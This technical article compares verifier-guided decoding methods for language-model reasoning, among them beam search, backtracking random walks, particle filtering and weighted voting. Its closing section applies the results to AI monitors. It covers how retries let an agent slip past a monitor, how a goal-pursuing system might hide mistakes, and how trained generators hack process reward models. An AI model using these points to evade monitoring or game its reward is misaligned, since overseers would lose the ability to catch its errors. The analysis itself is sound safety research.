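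Step-wise sampling with the same exact values starts with 1 twice as often as with 0. When it starts with 0, the values in the second half lead it to the full reward, so its average reward is about 1/3. The beam does badly because it completely discards the lower-valued option, even though the other option's value is only twice as high.

Beam search still beats a single unguided sample, which has an average reward of about 1/683, but it loses to best-of-n sampling that generates the same number of bits. A beam of 512 that tries both continuations of every prefix generates about 12,300 bits, enough for 614 complete samples. At least one of those samples would earn the full reward about 26% of the time, and the exact verifier could pick it out at the end. Best-of-614 therefore has an average reward of about 0.26, more than 100 times that of beam search with the same verifier.

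The example proves that a beam can fail this badly, but not that it usually does. A beam of one would find the full reward if it instead scored each prefix by the best reward reachable from it. That value is much harder to learn, because training on the generator's ordinary rollouts estimates the average reward.

### A search that can erase steps

The late verifier's scores contained information about the previous step, though they could not help choose the next one. Rohatgi and colleagues use such information in VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), a random walk that can erase steps as well as add them. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for that step times the score of the resulting prefix. The weight for erasing the latest step is the score of the current prefix. VGB picks each move with probability proportional to its weight.

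In the *a*, *b*, *c* example, the prefix that scores 0.444 has continuations scoring 0.733, 0.667 and 0. Each continuation has a generator probability of 1/3, so the weights are 0.244 for adding *a*, 0.222 for adding *b*, 0 for adding *c* and 0.444 for erasing. From this prefix, the walk erases a step 49% of the time. If all three continuations had scored only 0.15, it would erase 75% of the time, so low scores for later steps can lead the walk to undo an earlier choice.

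Errors in the intermediate scores cancel because the walk uses the same score to enter a prefix and to back out of it. If the verifier overrates a prefix, the walk enters it more often but also backs out more often. In the long run, how often the walk visits a complete solution depends only on the generator's probability for that solution and the verifier's final score for it. If the final check is exact, complete solutions appear in the target proportions, whatever their length.

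The proof requires every intermediate score to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB then gets as close to the target as desired in a number of moves that grows roughly as *H*²(1 + ε)⁴. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix and need to run again several times, which raises the total to about *H*³. A known modification brings this back to *H*². For 20 steps, *H*² is 400, which is practical, but for a solution of 1,000 tokens scored one at a time, it is a million.

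Ordinary training does not guarantee a small error on every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for the method without its final check, assuming the relative error is small on average over prefixes of target solutions. They also prove that a small average over the generator's *own* text is not enough. In one construction with 20 steps, that average error is only about 0.1%, yet a single solution makes up at least half of the target, and on some version of the problem any method without a final check produces it at most once in 1,024 attempts. The generator rarely writes the prefixes that matter, so errors on them hardly affect the average. This is an extreme form of the shift that occurs when a search reaches prefixes missing from the verifier's training data.

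The experiments used small problems. In one, a small language model had to complete a string of brackets so that each bracket closed correctly. Its training data contained mostly square brackets, but the test prefix contained only round ones, so it rarely succeeded unaided. A trained value model guided each search, with one token per step. The table shows results for 3,000 completions.

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Different correct completions |
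| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unguided sample | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-wise sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each step | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates at each step | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Every guided method far outperformed the generator. Even with VGB's budget of 393 steps, enough for about 23 unguided samples, plain sampling would reach only 48% coverage. Searching by taking the best of eight candidates was more accurate than VGB and used about a third of the steps, but it kept producing the same 18 answers. With 32 candidates, its accuracy fell and it produced only one answer. VGB, by contrast, combined high accuracy with variety. The momentum version makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which saved about 80% of the steps.

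A second test gave VGB an exact final check and compared it with sampling unguided solutions until one was correct. VGB needed fewer steps on 10 of 12 prefixes, in one case 379 instead of 853. Unguided sampling needed fewer steps on the other two, which were among the three easiest for the generator.

Erasing steps is useful only if errors show up before the end. On one bracket prefix, the most common positions for the first error in step-wise sampling were tokens 4, 5, 6 and 8 of 17, and the average value estimate dropped soon afterwards. A search that could erase steps would have had time to act on the drop.

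The benefit also depended on the value model's input. Rohatgi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest generator in their experiments, to write test cases for Python functions. VGB was more accurate than step-wise sampling when the value model's input was the generator's activations averaged over all tokens so far. The advantage disappeared when the input was only the activations at the latest token. None of the experiments used a PRM or mathematical solutions, so they don't show whether VGB would recover the accuracy that beam search loses in that setting.

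## Decoding methods that rely less on the verifier

Beam search gives the verifier the most control because it keeps only the top scores and treats them as exact, so 0.91 always beats 0.90. Other decoding methods treat a score as uncertain evidence and leave part of the choice to the generator or to chance. A weighted vote gives the verifier the least control because it uses the scores only after sampling. Several methods fall between these extremes. Particle methods copy partial solutions at random, favouring those with higher scores. A decoder by Fadeeva and colleagues goes further and accepts or rejects each new step at random. The weighted random selection that Yu, Li and Wang tried and the VGB random walk are also intermediate methods.

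### The target distribution

Most of these methods approximate the same distribution over solutions. Let *P*(*y*) be the generator's probability of writing solution *y*, and *V*(*y*) the verifier's score for it. The target gives *y* a probability proportional to

*P*(*y*) × *V*(*y*)^α

The exponent α sets the strength of the guidance. At α = 0, the scores have no effect, and the target is the generator's own distribution. At α = 1, if *V*(*y*) is the exact chance that *y* is correct, the target is the distribution of the generator's correct solutions. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring solutions.

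The same rule can be used to choose a single step. In the pencil problem, suppose the solution so far is "3 × 12 = 36 pencils" and the generator has three possible next steps. Each score below is the step's correctness score times the chance of success after it, using the invented numbers given earlier.

| Next step | Score | α = 0 (generator alone) | α = 1 | α = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
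| Mia starts with 36 pencils | 0.69 | 30% | 46% | 16% |
| 36 − 8 = 28 are left | 0.82 | 30% | 54% | 84% |
| 36 ÷ 4 = 9 each | 0.005 | 40% | 0.4% | 0% |

At α = 1, the wrong step has almost no chance of being chosen, but the useful step is only slightly more likely than the restatement. At α = 10, the useful step is clearly the most likely. However, a high α favors the higher-scoring steps even when the scores rank them wrongly. With the correctness scores alone (0.99, 0.96 and 0.10), α = 10 would give the restatement a 58% chance and the useful step 42%.

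Raising α also amplifies errors in the scores. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that if every solution's score is within a factor of *e*^δ of the correct score, the total variation distance between the resulting target distribution and the correct one is at most tanh(αδ/2). For score errors of about 5%, that limit is 2.5% at α = 1, 24% at α = 10 and 46% at α = 20.

### Using scores only after sampling

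Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weight for each solution in a weighted vote:

log(*f*₁/*f*₀) + log(*q*(*m* − 1)/(1 − *q*))

*f*₁ and *f*₀ measure how common the solution's score is among correct and wrong solutions, *q* is the generator's chance of being right, and *m* is the number of different answers. For *q* = 0.4 and *m* = 5, the second term is 0.98. A solution whose score is three times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones then gets a weight of 2.08. If the score is instead four times as common among wrong solutions, the weight is −0.41, so the solution counts against its answer.

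An ordinary weighted vote can't count a low score against an answer, because its weights are the PRM scores, which are never negative. Two poor solutions that agree, with scores of 0.4 each, outvote a good one with 0.75. Kuang and colleagues' practical version uses the weight logit(*p*) − logit(*b*). Here *p* is the score, logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *b* is a threshold chosen on questions with known answers. With *b* = 0.5, the two poor solutions total −0.81 and the good one gets +1.10.

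Averaged over 35 pairs of generator and PRM, this vote was more accurate than an ordinary weighted vote while using 37% of the compute on MATH training problems and 21% on test problems. The best weights varied greatly between pairs, so each new pair needs its own labelled questions. The derivation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which is false when a generator produces one wrong answer more often than others.

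Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, use only the order of the scores. They noticed that best-of-N often succeeds or fails by luck. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, the chance that best-of-64 returned the right answer was between 10% and 90%. Their method estimates which answer best-of-*m* would return most often:

1. The generator writes *N* solutions, and the verifier scores them.
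2. The method draws *m* solutions from this pool at random, with replacement, and records the answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. It repeats the draw thousands of times and returns the answer it recorded most often.

The subset size *m* controls the verifier's influence. At *m* = 1 the method is a majority vote. At *m* = *N* the top solution wins at least 63% of the draws, so the method gives the same answer as best-of-N. A simple choice is √*N*, which rounds to 11 for *N* = 128. The top solution then wins 8% of the draws, the tenth 4%, and the bottom half combined 0.05%.

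The table gives results with 128 solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, each scored as a whole by a 3-billion-parameter verifier. MMLU-Pro is the set of ten-option questions used earlier.

| Method | MATH | MMLU-Pro mathematics | MMLU-Pro chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 66.4% | 65.6% | 52.5% | 80.4% | 76.2% |
| Best-of-128 | 64.0% | 66.1% | 49.0% | 81.0% | 77.7% |
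| Weighted vote | 67.5% | 64.4% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 54.9% |
| Majority of the Bests | 69.5% | 70.2% | 56.3% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The method beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and verifier. The weighted vote's collapse on CommonsenseQA shows the risk of relying on the size of the scores. Negative scores may have caused the collapse, because adding them up penalises answers that appear more often. A method that uses only the order of the scores avoids that problem.

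Majority of the Bests does worst relative to best-of-N when the verifier is accurate but the generator is rarely right, because most subsets of 11 solutions then contain no correct one. If the most common winner is wrong, the method is wrong nearly every time, while best-of-N might still succeed by luck.

### Finding the right selection pressure

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) directly adjust how strongly the score affects selection. They use *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of *n* finished responses with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. If the score is the logarithm of *V*, then exp(λ × score) equals *V*^λ, so λ plays the role of α.

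Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which true quality peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which score and true quality no longer correlate among the selected responses. The algorithm needs a sample of responses with known true quality, perhaps from a slower and better judge.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and quality for the top-scoring responses only. Even when this affected only 5% of responses, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once *n* reached about 50. In a second test, they trained small reward models on preference labels with 25% noise. True reward often rose and then fell as *n* grew, and either a smaller *n* or a tuned λ prevented the fall. When a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ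 = 0, which is unguided sampling.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as *n* grows, for any bounded measure of quality. This is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose responses are good only if their scores fall between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%. Best-of-n then returns a good response 31% of the time at *n* = 1, 42% at 3, 18% at 15 and 63% at 100, so there are two turning points. The theorem holds if quality first rises and then falls with the score. Otherwise, a search for the best *n* could stop at a lower peak.

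### Resampling partial solutions

Methods that act only on finished solutions cannot help if the generator never writes a correct one. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) uses *particle filtering*, a method from statistics, to let the verifier act earlier. The method keeps *N* partial solutions, called particles. The generator adds a step to each, and a PRM scores the results. The method then draws *N* particles with replacement, with probability proportional to exp(score), so a good prefix may appear several times and a poor one may be dropped. If prefixes are stored, this generates about as much text as *N* plain samples.

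The scale of the scores determines how strongly the PRM affects which prefixes survive. If the scores are probabilities, one prefix can be at most *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely to survive a draw as another. If they are log-odds, a prefix with a probability of 0.99 is 11 times as likely to survive as one with a probability of 0.90, so an overconfident PRM can largely determine which prefixes are kept.

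Puri and colleagues tested the method on 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a budget of 64. The split search is the set of independent beam searches Hugging Face proposed.

| Generator | One solution | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote | Split beam search | Particle filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
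| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering won every comparison, by the widest margins with the Llama generators. The results include no majority vote.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo adds an estimate of future success, called a twist. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) introduced it for language models, and *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) applied it to mathematics, with twists learned without human labels. In the version that Fadeeva and colleagues tested, each particle's weight is its new value estimate divided by its previous one. A prefix that rises from 0.30 to 0.50 gets a weight of 1.67, and one that falls from 0.60 to 0.55 gets 0.92. At the end, the verifier's score for the whole solution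 replaces the value estimate. Multiplying all the weights along a solution cancels the intermediate estimates, but a bad estimate can still eliminate a good prefix before the solution is finished.

With 25 particles and the Qwen generator, this method averaged 57.5% over the five benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for a weighted vote over 25 samples. It also scored lower on MATH (78.7% against 80.5%), where Puri and colleagues had found an advantage for particles with the same generator and PRM. The two particle methods and their budgets differ, but these results show that particle methods don't always have that advantage.

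Giannone and colleagues tried to prevent a few overconfident scores from dominating the search. During the first half of the search, when scores are least informative, their method flattens the weights whenever the effective sample size falls to half the number of particles or less. Suppose 8 particles have an effective sample size of 2 near the start. The method then divides the log weights by about 8/2 = 4, so a prefix that was 16 times as likely to survive as another becomes only twice as likely.

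The change raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 19.8% to 25.1%, averaged over budgets from 2 to 32, but lowered it on the 2024 problems from 21.6% to 21.0%. Giannone and colleagues write that the method helps most at small budgets, but their AIME results for the Qwen2.5 generators show larger gains when the average gives more weight to large budgets. They state that flattening cannot fix a verifier that is consistently wrong.

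### Accepting steps by chance

Fadeeva and colleagues call their decoder Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency. It uses a PRM's correctness score *V* for the newest step and a value model's estimate *Q* of eventual success:

1. The generator proposes one next step.
2. The decoder accepts it with probability *w* = (*VQ*)^α.
3. After a rejection, the generator proposes another step, up to five in total.
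4. If the decoder rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to *w*/(1 − *w*).
5. The process repeats until the solution is complete.
6. Five independent runs produce five solutions, and a majority vote picks the answer.

In the pencil example at α = 10, the decoder accepts the subtraction 13% of the time and the restatement 3% of the time. It therefore rejects all five proposals in 79% of cases, compared with 5% at α = 1. The fallback divides by 1 − *w* to correct for high-scoring steps being rejected less often.

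At α = 10, the decoder used the fallback for 20% of steps on MATH, 81% on OlympiadBench and 67% on average, although Fadeeva and colleagues describe it as relatively infrequent. With an exponent this high, a proposal with a combined score of 0.9 gets more than 50 times the weight of one with 0.6, so the fallback often comes close to picking the highest-scoring of the five proposals. The decoder then resembles five separate searches that each keep one prefix, followed by a vote. The baselines did not include that search, so it is unclear how much the random acceptance contributes.

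The decoder also departs from the target distribution when α is above 1. The exact rule raises each future score to the power α and then averages the results, but the decoder averages the scores first and then raises that average to the power α. If half the continuations score 1 and half score 0, the exact factor at α = 10 is 0.5 and the decoder's is about 0.001. The decoder therefore favours promising prefixes far more strongly than the target does.

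The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks. The last column uses the small ReProbe verifier instead of the 7-billion-parameter PRM.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma | Qwen, ReProbe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, 25 samples | 56.2% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 55.5% |
| Weighted vote, 25 samples | 59.4% | 55.3% | 70.2% | 55.0% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 57.5% | 56.5% | 69.1% | 49.5% |
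| Decoder, α = 1 | 59.5% | 60.8% | 70.3% | 53.7% |
| Decoder, α = 5 | 61.9% | 63.0% | 70.3% | 55.0% |
| Decoder, α = 10 | 63.1% | 62.5% | 69.7% | 54.9% |
| Decoder, α = 20 | 62.5% | 63.3% | 70.4% | 56.2% |

With Qwen, the decoder ranged from a tie with the weighted vote to a lead of 3.7 points. Weighting votes by each solution's lowest step score raised the weighted vote's average to 61.1%, which nearly halved that lead. With Gemma, the two methods tied. With ReProbe, only α = 20 beat a majority vote without a verifier.

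The compute comparison also depends on the generator. With Qwen at α = 10, the decoder takes an estimated 290 TFLOPs per MATH problem, against 253 for the weighted vote and 339 for step-score beam search. That estimate assumes the PRM and the value model share their 24 identical layers. The experiments ran them separately, which would take about 470 TFLOPs by the same formula. With Llama, the decoder's gain of 7 points took more than twice the compute of the weighted vote, even assuming shared layers.

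### What the ablations imply

Fadeeva and colleagues also varied the score and the selection rule separately. These are averages for Qwen with the large PRM:

| Method | Step score only | Value estimate only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search, top solution | 46.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Beam search, then a vote | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| Decoder, α = 5 | 61.0% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Decoder, α = 10 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

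Both the score and the selection rule matter. The value estimate and a final vote each helped beam search on their own, and together they raised it from 46.0% to 60.8%. Replacing beam search with the decoder at α = 10 added another 2.3 points.

The selection rule matters most when the score is poor. With the step score alone, the decoder beat ordinary beam search by almost 16 points, though a final vote also recovered 11 of those points. In the pencil example, random selection sometimes skips the restatement that strict selection would always keep, so the solution can still progress.

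Separate runs also kept more variety. On 100 OlympiadBench problems, the decoder at α = 5 produced at least one correct solution for 52, compared with 46 for plain sampling and 43 for step-score beam search. The lead over plain sampling is small, but guidance rarely raises coverage at all.

In another test, Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the verifiers' log-odds. Accuracy generally fell, but the decoder was comparatively stable, especially on ScienceQA, where beam search lost much more accuracy. Random noise is easier to handle for a method that averages over several runs, because a consistent error affects every run in the same way.

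One ScienceQA question asks whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". The answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. The generator often compared the words by meaning instead, and the verifier gave its highest scores to solutions that did this and answered "no". A majority vote got the question right, but the weighted vote and the decoder got it wrong. The verifier was only partly at fault, because the sampled solutions with the right answer also contained bad reasoning. In one, the generator concluded that "pink" would not be on the page and then chose "yes".

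These results count against a general rule to trust verifiers less. With Qwen and the large PRM, strong guidance at α = 10 did best, and α = 1 did worst. The exact optimum is unclear because, without the 100 logic puzzles, the averages at α = 5, 10 and 20 are all between 62.4% and 62.8%, and in a separate test on 100 problems per benchmark, performance peaked at an α of about 3 to 5.

A high α is less risky here than the theoretical limit suggests. The decoder considers at most five proposals per step, so it cannot make any step more than five times as likely as the generator does, however large α is. Even with the much weaker ReProbe, the strongest setting had the best average, although its 45.1% on CommonsenseQA was below the 47.8% from a majority vote over 25 plain samples.

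## What this means for learned overseers at inference time

A verifier that guides decoding is one kind of *learned overseer*, a trained model that judges another model's output while that model is running. Learned overseers have three main roles. They can steer generation by deciding which partial output continues, choose among finished outputs (as in best-of-N), or flag or block outputs that look wrong and let the rest through. *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the last role, in which a monitor that detects concerning behaviour can trigger automated safeguards or a human review.

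The losses in guided decoding are most directly evidence about overseers that steer generation. They tell us less about overseers that choose between outputs, and bear only indirectly on those that flag outputs, because an overseer selects more or less strongly depending on its role.

### Selection pressure in the three roles

Selecting at every step can change the output far more than selecting once at the end, as the earlier divergence calculation showed. A monitor that blocks a share *f* of outputs raises the probability of each remaining output by a factor of only 1/(1 − *f*).

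| Role | Example | Largest possible increase in an output's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | best of 5 at each of 8 steps | 390,625 times |
| Choosing | best of 5 finished outputs | 5 times |
| Flagging | blocks 50% of outputs | 2 times |
| Flagging | blocks 1% of outputs | 1.01 times |

A monitor that rarely blocks anything can't select for the unusual text it overrates. It can still miss a bad output or block a good one, but these errors don't compound as they do in a search.

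An overseer also has less information when it steers generation than when it scores a finished solution. *GPRM* (2026) presents a verifier that scores each step using the steps that follow it. Those later steps don't exist yet during a step-by-step search, so the generator has to complete every candidate before the verifier can score it.

Letting a monitored system retry can increase the pressure on its monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of attempts at a forbidden action, and an agent (a model that acts through software tools) retries after each block. If the monitor's misses are independent, at least one of 20 attempts gets through 64% of the time. Stopping the agent at the first block, or handing the case to a person, avoids this. Developers can also add pressure by retraining a model until the monitor no longer flags it.

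### Where the inference from mathematics is weak

Mathematics benchmarks differ from safety oversight in ways that could make learned overseers look either better or worse than they are.

More than a quarter of the labelled steps in PRM800K were not marked correct, while dangerous actions by a deployed system may be very rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Only about one flag in 112 would be for a dangerous action. A benchmark with many wrong steps hardly tests how a monitor performs when errors are this rare. Average accuracy is also a poor guide when a single miss could do serious harm.

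Another difference is that a system pursuing a goal its developers forbade might have a reason to hide its mistakes, unlike a generator working on an algebra problem. Benchmark error rates would then be too optimistic. But some safety judgements are easier than mathematical ones. For example, noticing that an agent has deleted files it was told to keep may take less skill than finding a subtle error in a proof.

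A PRM also reads only what the generator writes down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on monitors that read a model's internal activations. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI also describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques in the wider field as poorly understood.

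The percentages from 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRMs therefore don't transfer to these monitors, but the argument about selection applies to any imperfect score, including theirs. The more often a system selects on the score, the more the result depends on the score's errors.

### Training a generator on the scores

Training puts much stronger pressure on a PRM than search does. In *Reward Under Attack*, an ICML paper, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. Because correctness was not rewarded directly, the researchers could check whether accuracy rose with the score.

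| PRM used as the reward | PRM score after training | Accuracy | What the generator learned to write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | above 0.8 | peaked at 3–4% | elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 1.0 | 0% | one opening sentence with no mathematics |

The abstract combines the two runs, reporting scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the collapse took fewer than 100 training steps. The generator eventually answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM is meant to detect errors, and that sentence contains none. The response is an extreme form of the stalling that Fadeeva and colleagues saw in beam search.

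To estimate how much of the higher score in the Skywork run came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained generator's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy hardly changed.

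AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem, and a generator this small solves almost none of them to begin with. The experiment shows that PRM scores can rise to near the maximum without any gain in accuracy, but not how much the same training would harm a generator that could already solve the problems.

Search with a fixed generator is more limited than training. Suppose a generator stops after an empty opening sentence once in 10,000 attempts. Picking the best of five candidates at that point raises the chance to at most 5 in 10,000, and the generator is unchanged for the next problem. Training carries its gains from one round to the next, so if each round made the empty answer five times as likely, six rounds would make it the usual answer. The effects of search compound only within one solution. Search can therefore string together steps that the generator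 already writes fairly often, such as restatements, but it rarely reaches outputs that the generator almost never produces.

The same Qwen PRM has improved accuracy over a single sample in several guided searches, so the training result predicts search results poorly. It is a more direct warning to developers who plan to train a model on its monitor's verdicts.

### Do static tests identify good guides?

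Most tests of a verifier are *static*, meaning that its scores don't affect which solutions it is given next. Researchers collect a fixed set of solutions, have the verifier score them, and compare the scores with known labels.

Tiwari and colleagues also ran static tests, and the results on style looked reassuring. Rewording ordinary solutions changed the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, compared with the drop of 0.17 for the trained generator's solutions. The comparison is imperfect because the static test used a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and the training run used the smaller one. Still, ordinary solutions had not been optimised to score well on the PRM, so rewording had little score inflation to remove.

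Another of their static tests did give some warning. Deleting the question and leaving only the solution lowered the Qwen PRM's score by just 0.07 on average. A PRM that scores a solution almost as highly without the question has little ability to detect when the solution doesn't address it.

Tests with deceptive text would have ranked the PRMs wrongly. When the researchers added text optimised to fool each PRM, the average score of eight flawed solutions to new problems rose from 0.31 to 0.92 with the small Skywork PRM, but fell from 0.29 to 0.25 with Qwen's. Qwen's PRM looked far more robust, but the training run that used it ended with an empty answer to every problem.

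#### Changes that should not matter

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PRM scores stay stable when a solution is changed in ways that don't affect its correctness. It used 4,687 solutions, many with a planted error. One change added steps that only restate or recheck earlier ones, another reordered steps where the logic allowed it, and a third inserted confident words such as "clearly". The table shows how well each PRM's scores correlated with correctness, and how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10%.

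| PRM | Correlation, original | With restatements | Reordered | Score up over 10%, restatements | Score up over 10%, reordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

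Confident words lowered the correlation by at most 0.02. This agrees with the rewording results of Tiwari and colleagues, which show that on ordinary solutions PRMs react little to word choice but considerably to the number and order of steps. RLHFlow's apparent stability means little, because its scores barely tracked correctness in the first place.

Averaging the step scores explains part of the effect. Suppose a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r*, and someone adds *m* restatements with an average score of *s*. The overall average changes by

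*m*(*s* − *r*) / (*k* + *m*)

Adding two restatements scored at 0.99 to a four-step solution raises its average from 0.60 to 0.73 if the solution was weak, but only from 0.90 to 0.93 if it was strong. Padding therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong solutions, which makes them harder to tell apart. With a product or a minimum, an extra step can't raise the score by itself, so Qwen's 47.6% is probably better evidence about averaged scores than about how the PRM would perform in a search that multiplies them.

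Some of the reordered solutions may also have been invalid, in which case a lower score would be correct. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid, but the researchers dropped only about 6% of the full set for all reasons combined. Shihab and colleagues did not run a search, so it is unclear how much any of these instabilities would reduce accuracy.

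#### Finding errors, picking answers and guiding

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares a static test of PRMs with their actual use. The Qwen team trained four PRMs on different kinds of step label. It tested each on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection on seven benchmarks, with solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Source of the step labels | Finding the first error (average F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
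| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Among the last three PRMs, the better a PRM was at finding errors, the worse it was at picking answers. However, their best-of-8 scores differ only slightly, and none of the four PRMs beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

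One proposed reason for the mismatch is that some solutions reach the right answer through a wrong step. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM that correctly rejects it can lose points. Four widely used PRMs also gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so they were largely judging the answer. That can work well in best-of-N, but a search has no answer to judge until its last step.

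The same paper's guided search with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which kept one of eight candidates at each step, is a harder test of the static scores. The last column averages the six benchmarks other than MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions.

| Method | Finding the first error (F1) | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote, 8 samples | – | 62.5% | 62.6% |
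| Guided by Skywork's 7B PRM | 42.1 | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| Guided by Qwen's 7B PRM | 73.5 | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Guided by Qwen's 72B PRM | 78.3 | 66.6% | 65.1% |

Across six of the seven benchmarks combined, a 31-point lead in finding errors made no difference to guidance, and neither 7-billion-parameter PRM beat a majority vote. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved error finding by only 5 points but raised guided accuracy by 2.6 points. The value model in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also guided search well despite being poor at finding errors.

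Static tests can rule out bad PRMs. Liu and colleagues found that search accuracy generally rose with a PRM's ability to detect errors, and a PRM that can't distinguish right from wrong in ordinary solutions is unlikely to guide well. But a good static score doesn't establish that guidance will help. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) similarly concludes that "Good Classifiers do not always make Good Navigators", and recommends testing a PRM on the solutions its target generator writes during inference.

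### Verifiers that reason before scoring

The best argument for relying on a learned guide comes from stronger verifiers. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to write out a check of every step before giving a verdict. They trained on only 1,000 written checks, containing about 8,000 step labels. They kept a check only if all its verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K.

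ThinkPRM-1.5B, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, guided beam search on 100 MATH problems, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator. It beat an ordinary PRM built on the same base model by about 5 points, although the ordinary PRM had been trained on 712,000 step labels. With 16 beams, it beat the best of the larger existing PRMs tested by more than 7 points. Averaging four independent checks added more than another 5 points.

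A 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning verifier also beat an unguided majority vote on MATH and AIME problems when it scored finished solutions. Outside mathematics, it beat the ordinary PRM by 8 points on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming tasks. The ordinary PRM got substantially worse on the physics questions at 32 samples, while the reasoning verifier did not. These results are encouraging for oversight because monitors will often be used on material unlike their training data.

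The search results compare one verifier with another. They show that verifiers that reason are better guides, but not that guidance beats plain sampling with the same compute. With 100 problems and accuracy near 70%, each figure has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. The search also took the most common answer among its finished beams, which had already made up for weak guidance in the experiments of Fadeeva and colleagues.

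Counting the verifier's compute could change the comparison. Suppose solutions have ten steps of 50 tokens, the search scores 16 candidates at each step, and each check takes 1,000 tokens, about the average in the training set. The generator writes 8,000 tokens and the verifier writes 160,000. Even if the verifier is half the size of the generator, the search uses as much compute as about 176 unguided solutions. Singhi and colleagues found that counting compute this way favours the majority vote in best-of-N.

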